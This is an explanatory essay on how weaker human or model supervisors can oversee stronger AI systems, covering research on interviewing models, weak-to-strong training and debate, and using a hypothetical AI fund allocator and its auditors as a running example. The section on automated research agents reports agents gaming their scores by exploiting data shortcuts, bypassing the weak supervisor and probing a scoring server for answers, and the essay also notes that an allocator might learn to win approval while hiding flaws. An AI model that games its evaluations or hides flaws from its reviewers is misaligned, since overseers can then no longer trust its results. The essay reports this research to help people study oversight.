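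Looking for contradictions works only if the model contradicts itself. An allocator that gave the same false account of inflation in every interview would pass this test, whether it was deceiving the auditor or was mistaken.

Before the conversation, half of the participants also read two arguments written by the model, one for each answer. They scored 73%, against 69% for the others, but the difference is not statistically reliable. They did clearly better on the questions the model had got wrong, which made up a quarter of the total. If the whole four-point difference came from those questions, it would amount to about 16 points there. Recchia and colleagues had not planned to compare the groups on those questions, so the comparison needs repeating. The arguments also made people move less towards the model's answer in general, and a planned test did not show that they had become better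 at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. Some of the benefit may therefore have come from greater reluctance to trust the model. Debate experiments, in which the judge hears from an opposing model, test the idea more fully.

The researchers promised half of the participants £6 if their questioning style proved useful, but the offer made no measurable difference. To test usefulness, they had GPT-3.5 imitate each participant's style on new questions. No style raised the model's accuracy by the required ten points. The best came from a participant who had held very long conversations, and raised accuracy from 75% to 84.9%. Recchia and colleagues think the extra length mainly gave the model more steps in which to correct itself. An auditor could improve some of the allocator's proposals in this way, but would still not know which proposals were flawed.

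### Twenty minutes of online research

Auditors can also look things up. In Study 2, Recchia and colleagues hired 106 British freelancers who had done well on a trial version of the task, and gave them 48 questions each over several weeks. The questions covered much the same subjects as before. Participants first marked on a slider how likely they thought each answer was. They then read an answer with reasoning from GPT-4, a stronger OpenAI model, and adjusted the slider. GPT-4 was right on 36 of the 48 questions. Finally, participants researched the question online for about 20 minutes, without AI chatbots, and gave a last estimate. About half also received six suggestions from GPT-4 on what to look up to check its answer.

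A separate group of ten people did the research without seeing anything from an AI.

| Method | Average accuracy | Spread between people (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| Copying GPT-4 every time | 75% | none |
| GPT-4's answer, then research | 74% | 4 points |
| GPT-4's answer and suggestions, then research | 73% | 6 points |
| Research without AI (10 people) | 73% | 12 points |

GPT-4 alone and web research alone were each right about three-quarters of the time. People who had both did no better, even though any conflict between the two was a warning that one was wrong. Their scores varied little, which suggests that most of them ended up close to GPT-4's answers. Of the ten people who worked without GPT-4, two scored 90% and 88%, higher than anyone in the main experiment, and two scored 50% and 58%. Seeing GPT-4's answers may have held good researchers back, but ten people are too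 few to show this, and the possibility deserves a proper test.

People had already moved towards GPT-4's answers after reading its reasoning, and 20 minutes of checking moved them further. The checking helped somewhat, since this second shift was larger when GPT-4 was right than when it was wrong. But on average, people also became more confident in its wrong answers.

GPT-4's suggestions didn't help. Recchia and colleagues asked experts to review the suggestions for the 12 questions GPT-4 had got wrong. According to the 2026 version, the experts thought only 39% of these suggestions were likely to lead a non-expert in a useful direction, and only 55% of those GPT-4 had marked as high priority. An auditor who asks the allocator which parts of a proposal to check would rely on it in much the same way.

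### Deference and the biases behind it

*Deference* means accepting the stronger system's answer in the belief that it knows better. This can be reasonable. Someone who knows nothing about evidence law and has only GPT-4's answer to go on will be right 75% of the time by following it and 50% of the time by guessing. One Study 2 participant quoted by Recchia and colleagues could not make sense of a legal question even after researching it, and wrote, "I had no choice but to lean towards the answer AI provided". But an auditor who always defers provides no oversight, even if each decision is sensible.

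*Automation bias* is the tendency to assume that a machine's answer is correct and to pay too little attention to evidence against it. *Confirmation bias* is the broader tendency to look for, or give too much weight to, evidence that supports what one already believes. The two can be hard to separate in practice, because a person who trusts a machine already believes its answer. Recchia and colleagues interpret the rising confidence in Study 2 as confirmation bias. Participants expected GPT-4 to be right, and when they found support for any part of its answer, they may have become surer of the whole.

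Several participants also wrote that they trusted the AI more because they had found nothing to contradict it. This reasoning is valid up to a point. Suppose that 20 of the allocator's 200 proposals are flawed, and that an auditor's research exposes 30% of the flawed ones and never casts doubt on a sound one. The auditor catches 6 flawed proposals and passes the other 194, of which 14 are flawed. So when a search finds nothing, the auditor's confidence that the proposal is sound should rise only from 90% to 93%.

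A correct reasoner's average confidence in the 20 flawed proposals would meanwhile fall from 90% to about 65%, because confidence in the six exposed ones would drop to zero. In general, people who give evidence its proper weight become less confident, on average, in false claims as they see more evidence. In Study 2, however, people's confidence in false answers rose. Bias probably explains part of this, but some of GPT-4's errors may also have been ones that a careful person would make after reading ordinary web pages. An unbiased auditor could go wrong in the same way by checking the allocator against the same economic commentary that its developer used for training.

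Results like these are common outside AI safety research. Recchia and colleagues cite a review by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) of 106 experiments in which people worked with AI systems. When the AI was better at a task than the people, the two together typically did worse than the AI alone. When the people were better, the two together did better than either alone.

### Steering a model through small decisions

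The models in these experiments are old. Bowman and colleagues used one from 2022, and Recchia and colleagues used two from the first half of 2023. Newer models make fewer errors and probably contradict themselves less, which would make cross-examination less effective. But they can also give auditors clearer explanations and better sources.

In their website experiment, Zhou and colleagues used much newer models. The non-expert starts with a vague request, such as one for a recipe-sharing site. The system divides the job into a tree of smaller topics and, for each one, asks the person to choose between or rank a few options. The person can also answer "don't care" or "don't know". After each topic, the system summarises the answers and revises the rest of the tree. At the end, a model writes the full requirements. The score is the share of requirements in a hidden reference document that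 the result meets.

| Model writing the requirements | No conversation | Free conversation | Small decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 48% | 50% | 67% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 60% | 57% | 62% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 46% | 36% | 55% |

For all three models, having the user make small decisions worked better than free conversation, and for two of them free conversation worked worse than no conversation. This is some evidence that an open-ended interview is a poor way for a non-expert to direct a capable system. But these runs used a simulated user. The only human test involved one person and ten cases, and the score also rose as that person made more decisions.

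Zhou and colleagues also trained the system that asks the questions. When they rewarded it only for drawing fewer "don't care" replies from the simulated user, the average score rose from 52.7% to 53.6%. When they added rewards based on the reference document, it reached 55.9%. So even in this setting, feedback based on the right answers improved the score more than the non-expert's reactions did.

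The website experiment does not measure error detection. A person who wants a website is the authority on what it should do, and the hard part is drawing out those wishes. A fund's owner is in the same position when it writes a mandate, because only the owner can decide how much risk to bear or which countries to avoid. A finance ministry could use a series of small decisions to write a more precise mandate, which would give the auditor more rules to check against. But whether the allocator's model of inflation is right does not depend on anyone's preferences. The "don't know" replies may be the most useful part of the method for an auditor, because they would show where the office needs to hire an expert. Zhou and colleagues warn that the system can build on an early misunderstanding, and say they do not intend it for safety-critical uses.

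### Interviewing the allocator

These results suggest that interviewing the allocator and reading the sources it cites will raise auditors' confidence more than their detection rate. An audit office could test this with a set of proposals, some of which have known flaws. Auditors would estimate the probability that each proposal is sound, once after reading it and again after the interview and research. If their average estimate for the flawed proposals rises, the result from Study 2 holds for them too. If it falls, and they reject far more of the flawed proposals than the 20% to 40% that Study 1 would suggest, the prediction is wrong.

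In both the experiments and the audit, the supervisor knows less than the system, believes that it is usually right, and learns its answer before checking. Learning the answer first is hard to avoid, because the allocator submits only proposals it recommends. But an office could have one auditor study the question, such as whether the fund should own more infrastructure, before opening the proposal. Participants in the 2022 experiment similarly said that asking for background facts first kept the model's false answers from swaying them.

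In other ways, the experiments are a poor match for auditing. The participants chose between two or four answers, while an auditor must decide whether a long argument is sound and can ask for more evidence before deciding. The models in Recchia and colleagues' experiments were wrong on one question in four. If the allocator were wrong on one proposal in ten, auditors would have even more reason to trust it than the participants had to trust those models.

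Training might help, depending on what the auditors learn. Study 1 participants received instruction in questioning techniques and still scored below the model. In Study 2, professional experience in law or medicine did not predict better results. This was a weak test, because only 10 people reported legal experience and 16 medical experience, and medical knowledge would help with only the 12 surgery questions out of 48. Recchia and colleagues acknowledge that the strong bias they found may not appear in expert judges. Training in finance therefore looks more promising than training in interviewing, though no training could make auditors know more than the allocator. Professional scepticism may also give auditors some protection. Experiments on practising auditors address this directly.

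Auditors would also have far more time. An office of seven, the size of the one that serves Norges Bank's Supervisory Council, could spend more than a working week on each of 200 proposals a year if it did nothing else. Nobody has shown that the extra time would help. In the second phase of Study 2, Recchia and colleagues let people research for longer than 20 minutes and paid them $15 for each correct answer. Few took longer, and their confidence in wrong answers still rose. If people mostly use their time to collect support for what they already believe, a week could leave them more confident in a flawed proposal than 20 minutes would.

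Access to records seems the best reason to expect auditors to do better. With the stories, people could compare what the model said with the text, and their final confidence roughly matched their accuracy. An audit office with legal powers could demand the allocator's data, its trading records and the earlier versions of its forecasts, including material the allocator had not cited. The office would have to choose these records itself, since few of GPT-4's suggestions were useful. Records would let auditors catch a toll-road proposal that overstated past traffic or left out a failed forecast. They would help much less if every figure were accurate but the allocator had drawn a flawed conclusion from them.

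## Training a strong model on a weaker supervisor's labels

Burns and colleagues trained strong models on weaker models' labels and found that the strong models usually became more accurate than the weaker ones, an effect they called *weak-to-strong generalization*. Later researchers have repeated the result and improved on it. So a developer might well improve the allocator by training it on verdicts from auditors who cannot reliably judge its proposals, even if this doesn't make the allocator easier to audit.

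### Three accuracies and a ratio

In these experiments, a small language model rather than a human takes the auditor's place, and a larger model takes the allocator's. Both have already learned from a large body of text, a stage called *pretraining*. The researchers then follow three steps.

1. They train the small model on correct answers to part of a dataset, which makes it the weak supervisor. They measure its accuracy on test questions and have it answer a fresh batch of questions. Those answers, mistakes included, are the *weak labels*.
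2. They train the larger model, the *student*, on the weak labels and measure its accuracy on the test questions.
3. They train another copy of the larger model on correct answers. Its accuracy is the *ceiling*, an estimate of the best the larger model can do on this task.

The *performance gap recovered* (PGR) is the share of the distance between the weak supervisor and the ceiling that the student covers:

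PGR = (student − weak supervisor) / (ceiling − weak supervisor)

Suppose an office has a test set of old proposals, half of them sound and half flawed, so that guessing scores 50%. Its auditors mark 60% of them correctly. An allocator trained on the auditors' verdicts marks 75% correctly, and the same allocator trained on correct verdicts marks 85% correctly. Then

PGR = (75 − 60) / (85 − 60) = 15 / 25 = 0.6

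A PGR of 0 means the student only matches its supervisor, and a PGR of 1 means the weak labels worked as well as correct ones. A negative PGR means the student is worse than its supervisor.

Because PGR is a ratio, it doesn't measure how good the student is. Auditors with 51% accuracy, a student with 54% and a ceiling of 56% also give a PGR of 0.6, though none of the three is much better than chance.

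A high PGR can also reflect knowledge the student had before it saw the labels. In *Trust Functions*, Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) used a teacher that answered 43.1% of a set of multiple-choice questions correctly. One of their students scored 73.8% before any training on labels, 74.7% after training on randomly chosen weak labels, and 81.2% after training on correct ones. By the formula above, the student's PGR was already 0.81 before training, and the weak labels raised it only to 0.83. The researchers instead measured improvement from the student's own starting score, and found that the weak labels recovered 12% of the gap between that score and the score with correct labels. An auditor told that an allocator learned well from the office's verdicts should ask how well it performed before training on them.

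### Results from 2023 and since

Burns and colleagues used models from the GPT-4 family on three kinds of task. The largest model took about ten million times as much computation to train as the smallest.

| Task | PGR with ordinary training | What improved it |
|---|---|---|
| 22 sets of language questions | Above 20% even across very wide gaps, and often above 50% for the largest students | Rewarding the student for confidence in its own answers (from about 25% to nearly 80% across the widest gap) |
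| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the smallest supervisors, above 40% when supervisor and student were close in size | Passing labels up through models of intermediate size |
| Predicting which chatbot reply people prefer | About 10%, and almost never above 20% | Extra training on the text of the replies (by roughly 10 to 20 points) |

The third task is the closest to what a developer would do with audit reports. A reward model predicts people's preferences, and developers use its scores to train a chatbot. Verdicts on proposals could train a reward model for an allocator in the same way. The method did worst on this task, and Burns and colleagues listed why as an open question.

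The confidence reward lets the student keep a high-confidence answer that disagrees with the label. Using this reward on an AI investment manager would train it to overrule the auditors whenever its confidence was high, which is sensible only if that confidence is usually justified.

Later work found that how much a student improves on its teacher depends heavily on the task. In *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Huang and Li, 2026), GPT-2, a small model from 2019, supervised a model with 14 billion parameters. On science questions, the teacher scored 64.7% and the student 77.9%, against a ceiling of 93.4%, a PGR of 46%. On yes-or-no questions about a passage, the teacher was about as accurate, at 64.9%, but the student reached only 65.9% against a ceiling of 89.9%, a PGR of 4%. The confidence reward raised the PGR on science questions to 61% but lowered it on the passage questions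 to −11%. An office therefore can't predict from its auditors' accuracy how well a model would learn from their verdicts.

### Why a student can beat its teacher

One reason is that the student already knows much of the economics. It only has to learn from the auditors' verdicts that they concern whether a proposal's reasoning is sound, and it can learn that even from rather poor verdicts.

Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested this explanation on 471 versions of two language models, saved at successive points in pretraining. They trained each version on a smaller model's labels and compared its performance with the smaller model's. The earliest versions failed to beat their supervisor. Later versions did, by a margin that grew and then levelled off. So the benefit depends on what the student already knows, and an allocator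 with a weak grasp of inflation would gain little from a weak supervisor's verdicts about it.

The other reason is that random mistakes tend to cancel out. Suppose auditors mark 100 very similar proposals, all of them flawed, and each verdict has a 60% chance of being right, independently of the rest. There is about a 97% chance that most of the verdicts are right. A student that looks for a pattern across the 100 will probably learn that such proposals are flawed, because the 40 or so wrong verdicts follow no pattern.

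In theory, a student can improve greatly on its teacher. In *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory*, Oliveira and Paquette (2026) analysed a simple kind of neural network and found conditions under which the student's error shrinks as the square of the teacher's. Cutting the teacher's error to a tenth would then cut the student's to a hundredth. Under other conditions, they found that the student does not improve on its teacher at all.

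### The mistakes it inherits

Some of the auditors' mistakes are systematic. Suppose that 80% of proposals are of a familiar kind, on which the auditors are right 75% of the time and make random mistakes otherwise. The other 20% rest on a faulty model of inflation that every auditor finds convincing, so the office is always wrong about them. Its overall accuracy is 80% × 75% = 60%, as before. A student that learned the patterns in these verdicts perfectly would be right about every familiar proposal, but wrong about every proposal with the faulty inflation model, because it would have learned the auditors' shared mistake as a rule. Its accuracy would be 80%, much better than the auditors' 60%.

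Whether a student really copies such a mistake depends on the student. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, worked this out for a simple class of learners. They split a supervisor's average squared error into a part the student can represent and a part it cannot. Call these I, for inherited, and F, for filtered out, and let A be the error the student would make even with correct labels. Then

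supervisor's error = I + F
student's error = I + A

The student beats its supervisor only if F is larger than A. In one of Li and Cai's examples, the supervisors have an average error of 5 in each of two situations. The student's error is 3 in the first and 6 in the second, because in the second it can represent the supervisors' largest mistake. The theory covers only linear learners, and Li and Cai tested it only on artificial data, but it may explain why two equally accurate supervisors can have students that differ so much in accuracy.

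The evidence from large language models is mixed. Burns and colleagues found that students agreed with their supervisors more often than the supervisors were right, so the students had copied some errors. But larger students copied fewer errors than smaller ones, perhaps because a large model has trouble imitating the peculiar mistakes of a small one. Burns and colleagues note that human mistakes may be easier to imitate, because language models learn from human writing, and warn that their results may look better than those human supervisors would get. Human writing includes a lot of plausible but wrong economic commentary, so a capable allocator could probably represent an auditor's misconceptions very well.

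Adding more labels would not remove a mistake the supervisor makes systematically. Yao and colleagues derived an upper bound on how far the student can end up from the right answer. One term in the bound is 2φ²/μ², where φ measures the supervisor's systematic bias and μ measures how strongly training pulls the student towards the truth. This term doesn't shrink as labels accumulate, and doubling the bias quadruples it. In their simulations, students that trained for too long drifted back towards the supervisor's level of error.

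Extra labels can even do harm. In *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Zeinalpour and Najafi (2026) studied students that learn by linear regression. In many of their cases, the student beats the teacher only if the number of labels falls within a middle range. With too few labels, the student learns little, and with too many, it reproduces the teacher's errors. In other cases they studied, more labels help because the student's size limits how much it can copy.

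Someone therefore has to decide when to stop training, and the best moment is hard to find without correct answers. On the language tasks, Burns and colleagues could raise PGR by about 10 points by "cheating", their term for choosing the stopping point with correct answers instead of the weak labels.

One partial remedy is to discard the labels that are probably wrong. Uzunoğlu and colleagues trained a small network to estimate, from the teacher's internal activity, whether each of the teacher's answers was right. They then trained students only on the answers most likely to be right by that estimate. The student that had gained less than a point from ordinary weak labels reached 80.9% accuracy, almost the same as with correct labels. On these multiple-choice questions, the filtered labels worked at least as well as correct ones in six of eight teacher-student pairings.

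But the filter had to learn from correct answers to other questions, and it became less reliable when the type of task changed, for instance from multiple choice to chess. An audit office can't observe its auditors' neural activity, but it could build a similar filter from records such as who reached each verdict and how long they took. However, the office has correct answers mostly for matters like contracts and valuations, and a filter built on those might be little help in deciding which verdicts on inflation models to trust.

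### Nine research agents and an answer key

AI agents have produced the strongest results so far. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (April 2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues had nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 search for better training methods. The weak supervisor had half a billion parameters and the student had four billion. The main task was to predict which of two chatbot replies people prefer. PGR on this kind of task was only about 10% in 2023.

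Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, with 800 combined hours of work costing about $18,000. With their methods, training on a very weak supervisor's labels worked almost as well on this dataset as training on correct answers.

The methods transferred better to mathematics than to code. According to Anthropic's summary of the study, *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the best method scored 0.94 on checking mathematics and 0.47 on checking computer code. The second-best scored 0.75 on mathematics but made the student worse on code. Wen and colleagues explain that this second method relied heavily on the student's untrained judgements, which were much poorer for code.

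The researchers also tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4, a far larger model, using Anthropic's production systems. It gained 0.5 points, which is within the noise. This is weak evidence that such methods fail at scale, because the researchers tried only one and suspect that they elicited the model's own preferences poorly. They used a method that had scored 0.78 rather than the one that had scored 0.97, although Anthropic's summary calls the method they used the agents' most effective.

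The agents also found ways to raise their scores without solving the problem. Some used patterns in the data that happened to go with correct answers. For example, the most common answer to a mathematics problem was usually right. Some checked programs by running them, which made the weak supervisor unnecessary. Others learned correct answers from the scoring server by changing a submission slightly and watching whether the score rose. Anthropic says the researchers detected and disqualified these entries. None of the researchers had predicted these tricks. Some of the patterns also held in test data chosen to differ from the training data, so an ordinary check would have missed them.

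The agents in this study needed the answer key to find their methods. They could submit unlimited attempts and received a PGR score for each one. A fund's auditor who used the second-best method on a new kind of proposal would have no such score, and so could not tell whether the result resembled the one for mathematics or the one for code.

Second, a developer may one day cite a high PGR as evidence that its allocator has learned properly from human supervision. An auditor can examine that claim without knowing any finance by asking who held the correct answers, how many times the developers consulted them, and whether anyone tested the final method on previously unused data.

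### A crisis missing from the auditors' files

In most of these experiments, the weak supervisor labels the same kind of material it learned from. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues, 2025) tested unfamiliar material. The supervisor, an older image-recognition model, learned to identify objects in ordinary photographs. It then labelled photographs that the researchers had degraded in 19 ways, and a stronger model trained on those labels. For 11 of the 19 kinds of degradation, the stronger model was less accurate than its supervisor.

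With undamaged photographs, the student's accuracy implies a PGR of about 61%. PGR averaged about 2% on three collections in which the unfamiliarity arose naturally, including wildlife photographs from cameras in new places and tissue slides from a new hospital.

The damage was smaller for text. In two pairings of models that judged product reviews, PGR fell from 31% to 11% and from 53% to 30% when the reviews came from unfamiliar reviewers. The students had more labels in the unfamiliar setting, so the true drop may be larger. Weak labels are therefore less useful on unfamiliar cases, but not always harmful.

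For a fund, the closest parallel is an audit office whose staff have worked only in calm markets. When a crisis begins, the allocator submits proposals unlike any the auditors have seen, and a developer trains it on their verdicts. If the image results carry over, the allocator could end up worse than the auditors at judging crisis proposals. The text results suggest it would still do better than the auditors, but by less than usual. Neither experiment tested a second danger, that the developer trains the allocator only on verdicts from calm years and then relies on it in a crisis.

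Ten years of files are quite likely to contain no crisis. If each year has a 5% chance of starting one, the chance that none starts in ten years is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. An allocator trained on verdicts based on the Norwegian fund's good record up to 2007, for example, would have learned little about the risks that hurt the fund in 2008.

Jeon and colleagues propose using several supervisors and letting the student learn how much weight to give each. This raised average PGR from about 2% to 16% on the three naturally unfamiliar image collections. The student usually gave the most weight to the best supervisor, without seeing any correct answers. The method worked because the supervisors differed in how well they labeled unfamiliar images.

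An office could try to get the same benefit by hiring people who had worked through different crises, but this would not help if they all had the same blind spot. Li and Cai show that disagreements between supervisors reveal how their errors differ but give no information about an error they share.

### Auditing an allocator that learned from audit verdicts

In the worked example, the auditors were 60% accurate, and the allocator reached 75% after training on their verdicts. The PGR of 0.6 isn't enough to work out what happens when the two disagree, because that depends on how much their mistakes overlap, as two invented cases with the same accuracies show.

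| Share of all verdicts | Mistakes unrelated | Many mistakes shared |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 45% | 55% |
| Only the allocator right | 30% | 20% |
| Only the auditors right | 15% | 5% |
| Both wrong | 10% | 20% |

When the allocator's and the auditor's mistakes are unrelated, the allocator is right in two-thirds of their disagreements. When many mistakes are shared, it is right in four-fifths. An auditor who knew only these figures would defer to the allocator every time. Agreement would not be very reassuring either, because when the two agree, both are wrong 18% of the time if their mistakes are unrelated and 27% of the time if many are shared.

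The column with shared mistakes is probably more realistic because it matches the pattern Burns and colleagues found. In it, the model and the auditors agree 75% of the time, more often than the auditors are right.

Training the allocator on the auditors' past verdicts would probably lower their detection rate. Suppose 20 of the allocator's 200 yearly proposals are flawed. Twelve have flaws of a kind the auditors usually recognise, and they catch 9 of these. They never notice the flaws in the other 8, so their detection rate is 45%. After the developer trains the allocator on their verdicts, it learns to withdraw those 12 proposals. The fund is better off because only 8 flawed proposals remain, but the auditors catch none of them. Their detection rate falls to zero, and every objection they still raise is a false alarm.

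Real training would be less tidy, but training the allocator on auditors' verdicts should reduce both the number of flawed proposals and the share of the remaining ones that auditors catch. An audit office could test this prediction by having an outside panel identify the flawed proposals from versions of the allocator before and after the training. The prediction would be wrong if auditors caught as large a share afterwards. It also assumes that the allocator learns what makes a proposal sound. If the allocator learned what wins approval instead, the flaws could remain and become harder to see.

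The office would benefit more directly if it trained its own checking model on its verdicts. A checker with 75% accuracy would help auditors with 60% accuracy, since it could point them to bad proposals they would otherwise pass. But it would probably still miss the kinds of problems they consistently miss. The office might also struggle to produce enough verdicts. Lang and colleagues used up to 10,000 weak labels for each task, and an office that reviews 200 proposals a year would need 50 years to produce that many.

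The office also could not find out how well the training had worked. All three accuracies in the PGR formula have to be measured against correct answers, and a fund's returns arrive too slowly to provide them. The office could measure how often the allocator agreed with its auditors, but a system that copied all their mistakes would score highest on that measure. Li and Cai constructed two situations in which the supervisors' labels and the trained students are identical, but learning from one of the supervisors helps the student in the first and harms it in the second. Without some correct answers, no method can reliably do better than a coin toss at telling the two situations apart.

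If finance professors marked just 100 old proposals for the office, the allocator's 15-point lead over the auditors would have a margin of error of roughly 10 to 13 points. That would usually be enough to show that the training had improved on the auditors, but not whether the allocator was right about the proposals that the professors also got wrong.

As in the audit, the supervisor in these experiments knows less than the student, and nobody corrects the labels before the student learns from them. But the weak models had first trained on correct answers to the same kind of question, while auditors rarely learn whether a verdict on an investment was right. The questions were also short, and people had already settled the answers, which may have appeared in some form in the student's pretraining text. That text also includes much of textbook finance, so training an allocator on auditors'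 verdicts could probably draw out that knowledge. The allocator's advantage might instead come from relationships in market data that no economist has described. Burns and colleagues expect that kind of knowledge to be harder to draw out, and their main experiments did not test it.

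## Debate and critique: giving the judge an opposing expert

An auditor who cannot find a flaw in a proposal might still recognise it when someone points it out. Recchia and colleagues found a hint of this: people who had read an argument for each answer did better on the questions the model had got wrong. Other researchers have tested this directly by having a second model argue against the first model's answer or criticise it. A good critic can greatly raise a weak judge's detection rate without adding false alarms, but a critic that is no better than the judge seems not to help.

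### Three ways to argue about one proposal

Suppose the allocator proposes moving 2% of the fund from government bonds to toll roads. The auditor could hear the arguments in three ways.

| Step | Consultancy | Debate | Proposer and critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The allocator proposes buying the roads | One model gets the case for buying, another the case for keeping the bonds | The allocator proposes buying the roads |
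| 2 | The allocator defends the purchase | Both models write an opening argument | A critic reads the proposal and states whether it agrees, and why |
| 3 | The auditor may ask questions | Each model replies to the other | The allocator and the critic may exchange replies |
| 4 | The auditor accepts or rejects the purchase | The auditor picks a side | The auditor accepts or rejects the purchase |

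An ordinary interview with the allocator is a form of *consultancy*, in which one model argues for one answer and a weaker judge decides whether to accept it. Experimenters often assign the consultant an answer, which is wrong half the time. This makes consultancy look worse than it would be with an allocator that defends only its own recommendations. In *open consultancy*, the model chooses which answer to defend, as the allocator would.

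In a *debate*, two models argue opposing positions. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed this in 2018 as a way to oversee AI, on the theory that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie. But if nine proposals in ten are sound, the opposing debater will spend most of its time attacking good investments. A *critic* can agree with a sound proposal, so the auditor learns more from its disagreement.

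### What the early judges could not see

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan, Hughes and colleagues had models debate questions about a text that the debaters could quote from but the judge could not read. Judges answered more accurately after a debate than after a consultancy. *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) also tested debate on mathematics, coding and logic problems that the judge could see in full. On those problems, debate had a smaller advantage over consultancy and did not consistently beat letting the judge answer alone.

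Some of the early gains therefore probably came from debaters finding evidence for the judge. This would also help an audit office if the allocator's files were too long to read. But an auditor with legal powers can demand the files, and the harder problem is a proposal she has read in full and still can't judge.

### A critic that beats the judge

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, studied that harder problem. They used 976 programming problems and 120 logic puzzles in which the solver infers a rule from a few coloured grids and applies it to a new one. In each of five pairings, a strong model proposed an answer, a second instance of the same model acted as critic, and a weaker model judged whether the answer was right. The judge saw the whole problem and answer. For comparison, the same judge also heard the proposer defend its answer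 without a critic.

Elasky and colleagues scored the judges by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong answers, so a judge cannot score well by approving everything. Debate beat consultancy by 14 to 16 points in three pairings and made no detectable difference in the other two. In one of those three pairings, the gain fell to 7 points when the judge received simpler instructions.

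Most of the improvement came from judges endorsing fewer wrong answers. In the three successful pairings, endorsed wrong answers fell by 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points as a share of all answers. Only about 26% to 40% of the proposers' answers were wrong, so the share of wrong answers that judges endorsed fell by roughly 23 to 28 points. The table gives approximate detection rates calculated from the published error counts.

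| Proposer and critic | Judge | Task | Judge's detection rate, consultancy | Judge's detection rate, debate | Critic's own detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 39% | 67% | 73% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 51% | 78% | 78% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Logic | 30% | 53% | 49% |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | 58% | 58% | 47% |
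| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | 62% | 57% | 63% |

A gain of this size would let the judge catch about five more of the 20 flawed proposals among the allocator's 200. At the first pairing's rates, the judge would catch 8 after a consultancy and 13 after a debate, with 8 or 9 false alarms either way. The consultancy result is almost identical to the reluctant auditor's in the earlier table. The debate result nearly matches the probing auditor's detection rate, with about a quarter of the false alarms. In signal detection terms, the distance between the judge's bell curves of suspicion grew from about 1.4 to about 2.1 standard deviations, so the critic made the judge better at telling wrong answers from right ones, not merely more suspicious.

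Hearing only the proposer's defence could make a judge worse at catching errors. When Claude Opus 4.5 saw just the answers to the logic puzzles, it rejected about 60% of the wrong ones and about 35% of the right ones. After reading the proposer's defence, it rejected only 4% of the right answers, but also only 30% of the wrong ones. When a critic was added, it rejected 53% of the wrong answers and 1% of the right ones. The rates for wrong answers are based on fewer than 50 cases, so they could easily be off by ten points or more. Still, an auditor who hears the allocator explain itself may drop justified objections along with mistaken ones.

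In the last two rows, the critic had nothing to add. Its macro-F1 was about the same as the judge's when the judge saw only the answer, and the gpt-oss critic caught fewer wrong answers than its judge did unaided. In the three successful pairings, the critic was clearly better than the unaided judge, and the judge ended up within three points of the critic's score. Elasky and colleagues also tried a stronger judge, the same size as the critic, on the programming problems. The gain from debate shrank from 14 points to 3 because that judge caught more errors without help.

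### Checking an objection or repeating it

A better critic helps only if the judge uses its objections. Elasky and colleagues had an AI model read samples of the judges' reasoning and mark whether the judge had done any checking of its own. In the successful pairings, when judges reached the right verdict, they had done their own checking in 78% to 100% of cases, depending on the format. In the other two pairings, judges checked less with a critic present. For gpt-oss, the rate fell from 67–82% without a critic to 16–31% with one. These judges summarised what the proposer and critic had said and then picked a side.

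In one success, a program was supposed to build a tree, a branching structure, with a given total size. The critic objected that the program accepted totals too small to be possible. The judge then devised a test that neither model had tried, requesting a tree with three nodes and a total of 3. Working through the program by hand, the judge found that the resulting tree had a total of 5 and rejected the answer. Without the critic, the judge had retraced the examples in the problem statement, found nothing wrong and approved the program.

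In one failure, the program gave the wrong result when the input was zero, and the critic named that exact case. The judge drew up a table showing that the program passed with a special rule for zero, but the program had no such rule. The judge approved it with 99% confidence. An auditor who recorded that the allocator had dealt with an objection, without checking the spreadsheet, would make the same mistake.

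Judges also need to check objections because critics invent some of them. One critic traced a correct program by hand, left out a step and declared the result wrong. When the proposer pointed out the missing step, the critic repeated the faulty trace. Such errors would matter more in an audit, where most proposals are sound. A critic with the same error rates as the strongest critic on the programming problems would object to about 23 of the 200 proposals, and 15 of those objections would be correct. A critic with the weakest one's error rates would object to about 42, and only 13 of those objections would be correct.

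Replies between the proposer and the critic added nothing measurable. In the successful pairings, judges who saw only the critic's opening statement agreed with judges who saw the full debate in 94% to 99% of cases. A second consultant, defending a separate answer, did not help on the programming problems either. An office could therefore commission one written critique of each proposal and skip the debate. For the Gemini models, using a single critique cut the estimated cost from $0.49 to $0.13 a puzzle.

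Elasky and colleagues warn that five pairings are too few to establish a general rule. Both conditions held in the three successful pairings and failed in the other two, so nobody can tell from these results whether one condition alone would be enough. The more capable models also had the better critics and the more careful judges, so general ability may explain part of the difference. No person has checked the AI reviewer's marks, though a fall from 82% to 16% is unlikely to be a marking error.

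The standard of correctness must also be clear. In earlier experiments by the same team, on different programming tasks, judges endorsed 90% of the wrong answers after a debate, compared with 30% when they saw the answer alone. The researchers traced this to faults in the tasks. One task required a series of dates that included both the first and the last day, but its hidden test accepted only a series one day shorter. Both models gave the sensible answer and the judge agreed, but the test marked it wrong. If a fund's mandate can likewise be read in two ways, a critic may produce a convincing objection to a purchase that the owner would have welcomed.

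### When people read the debate

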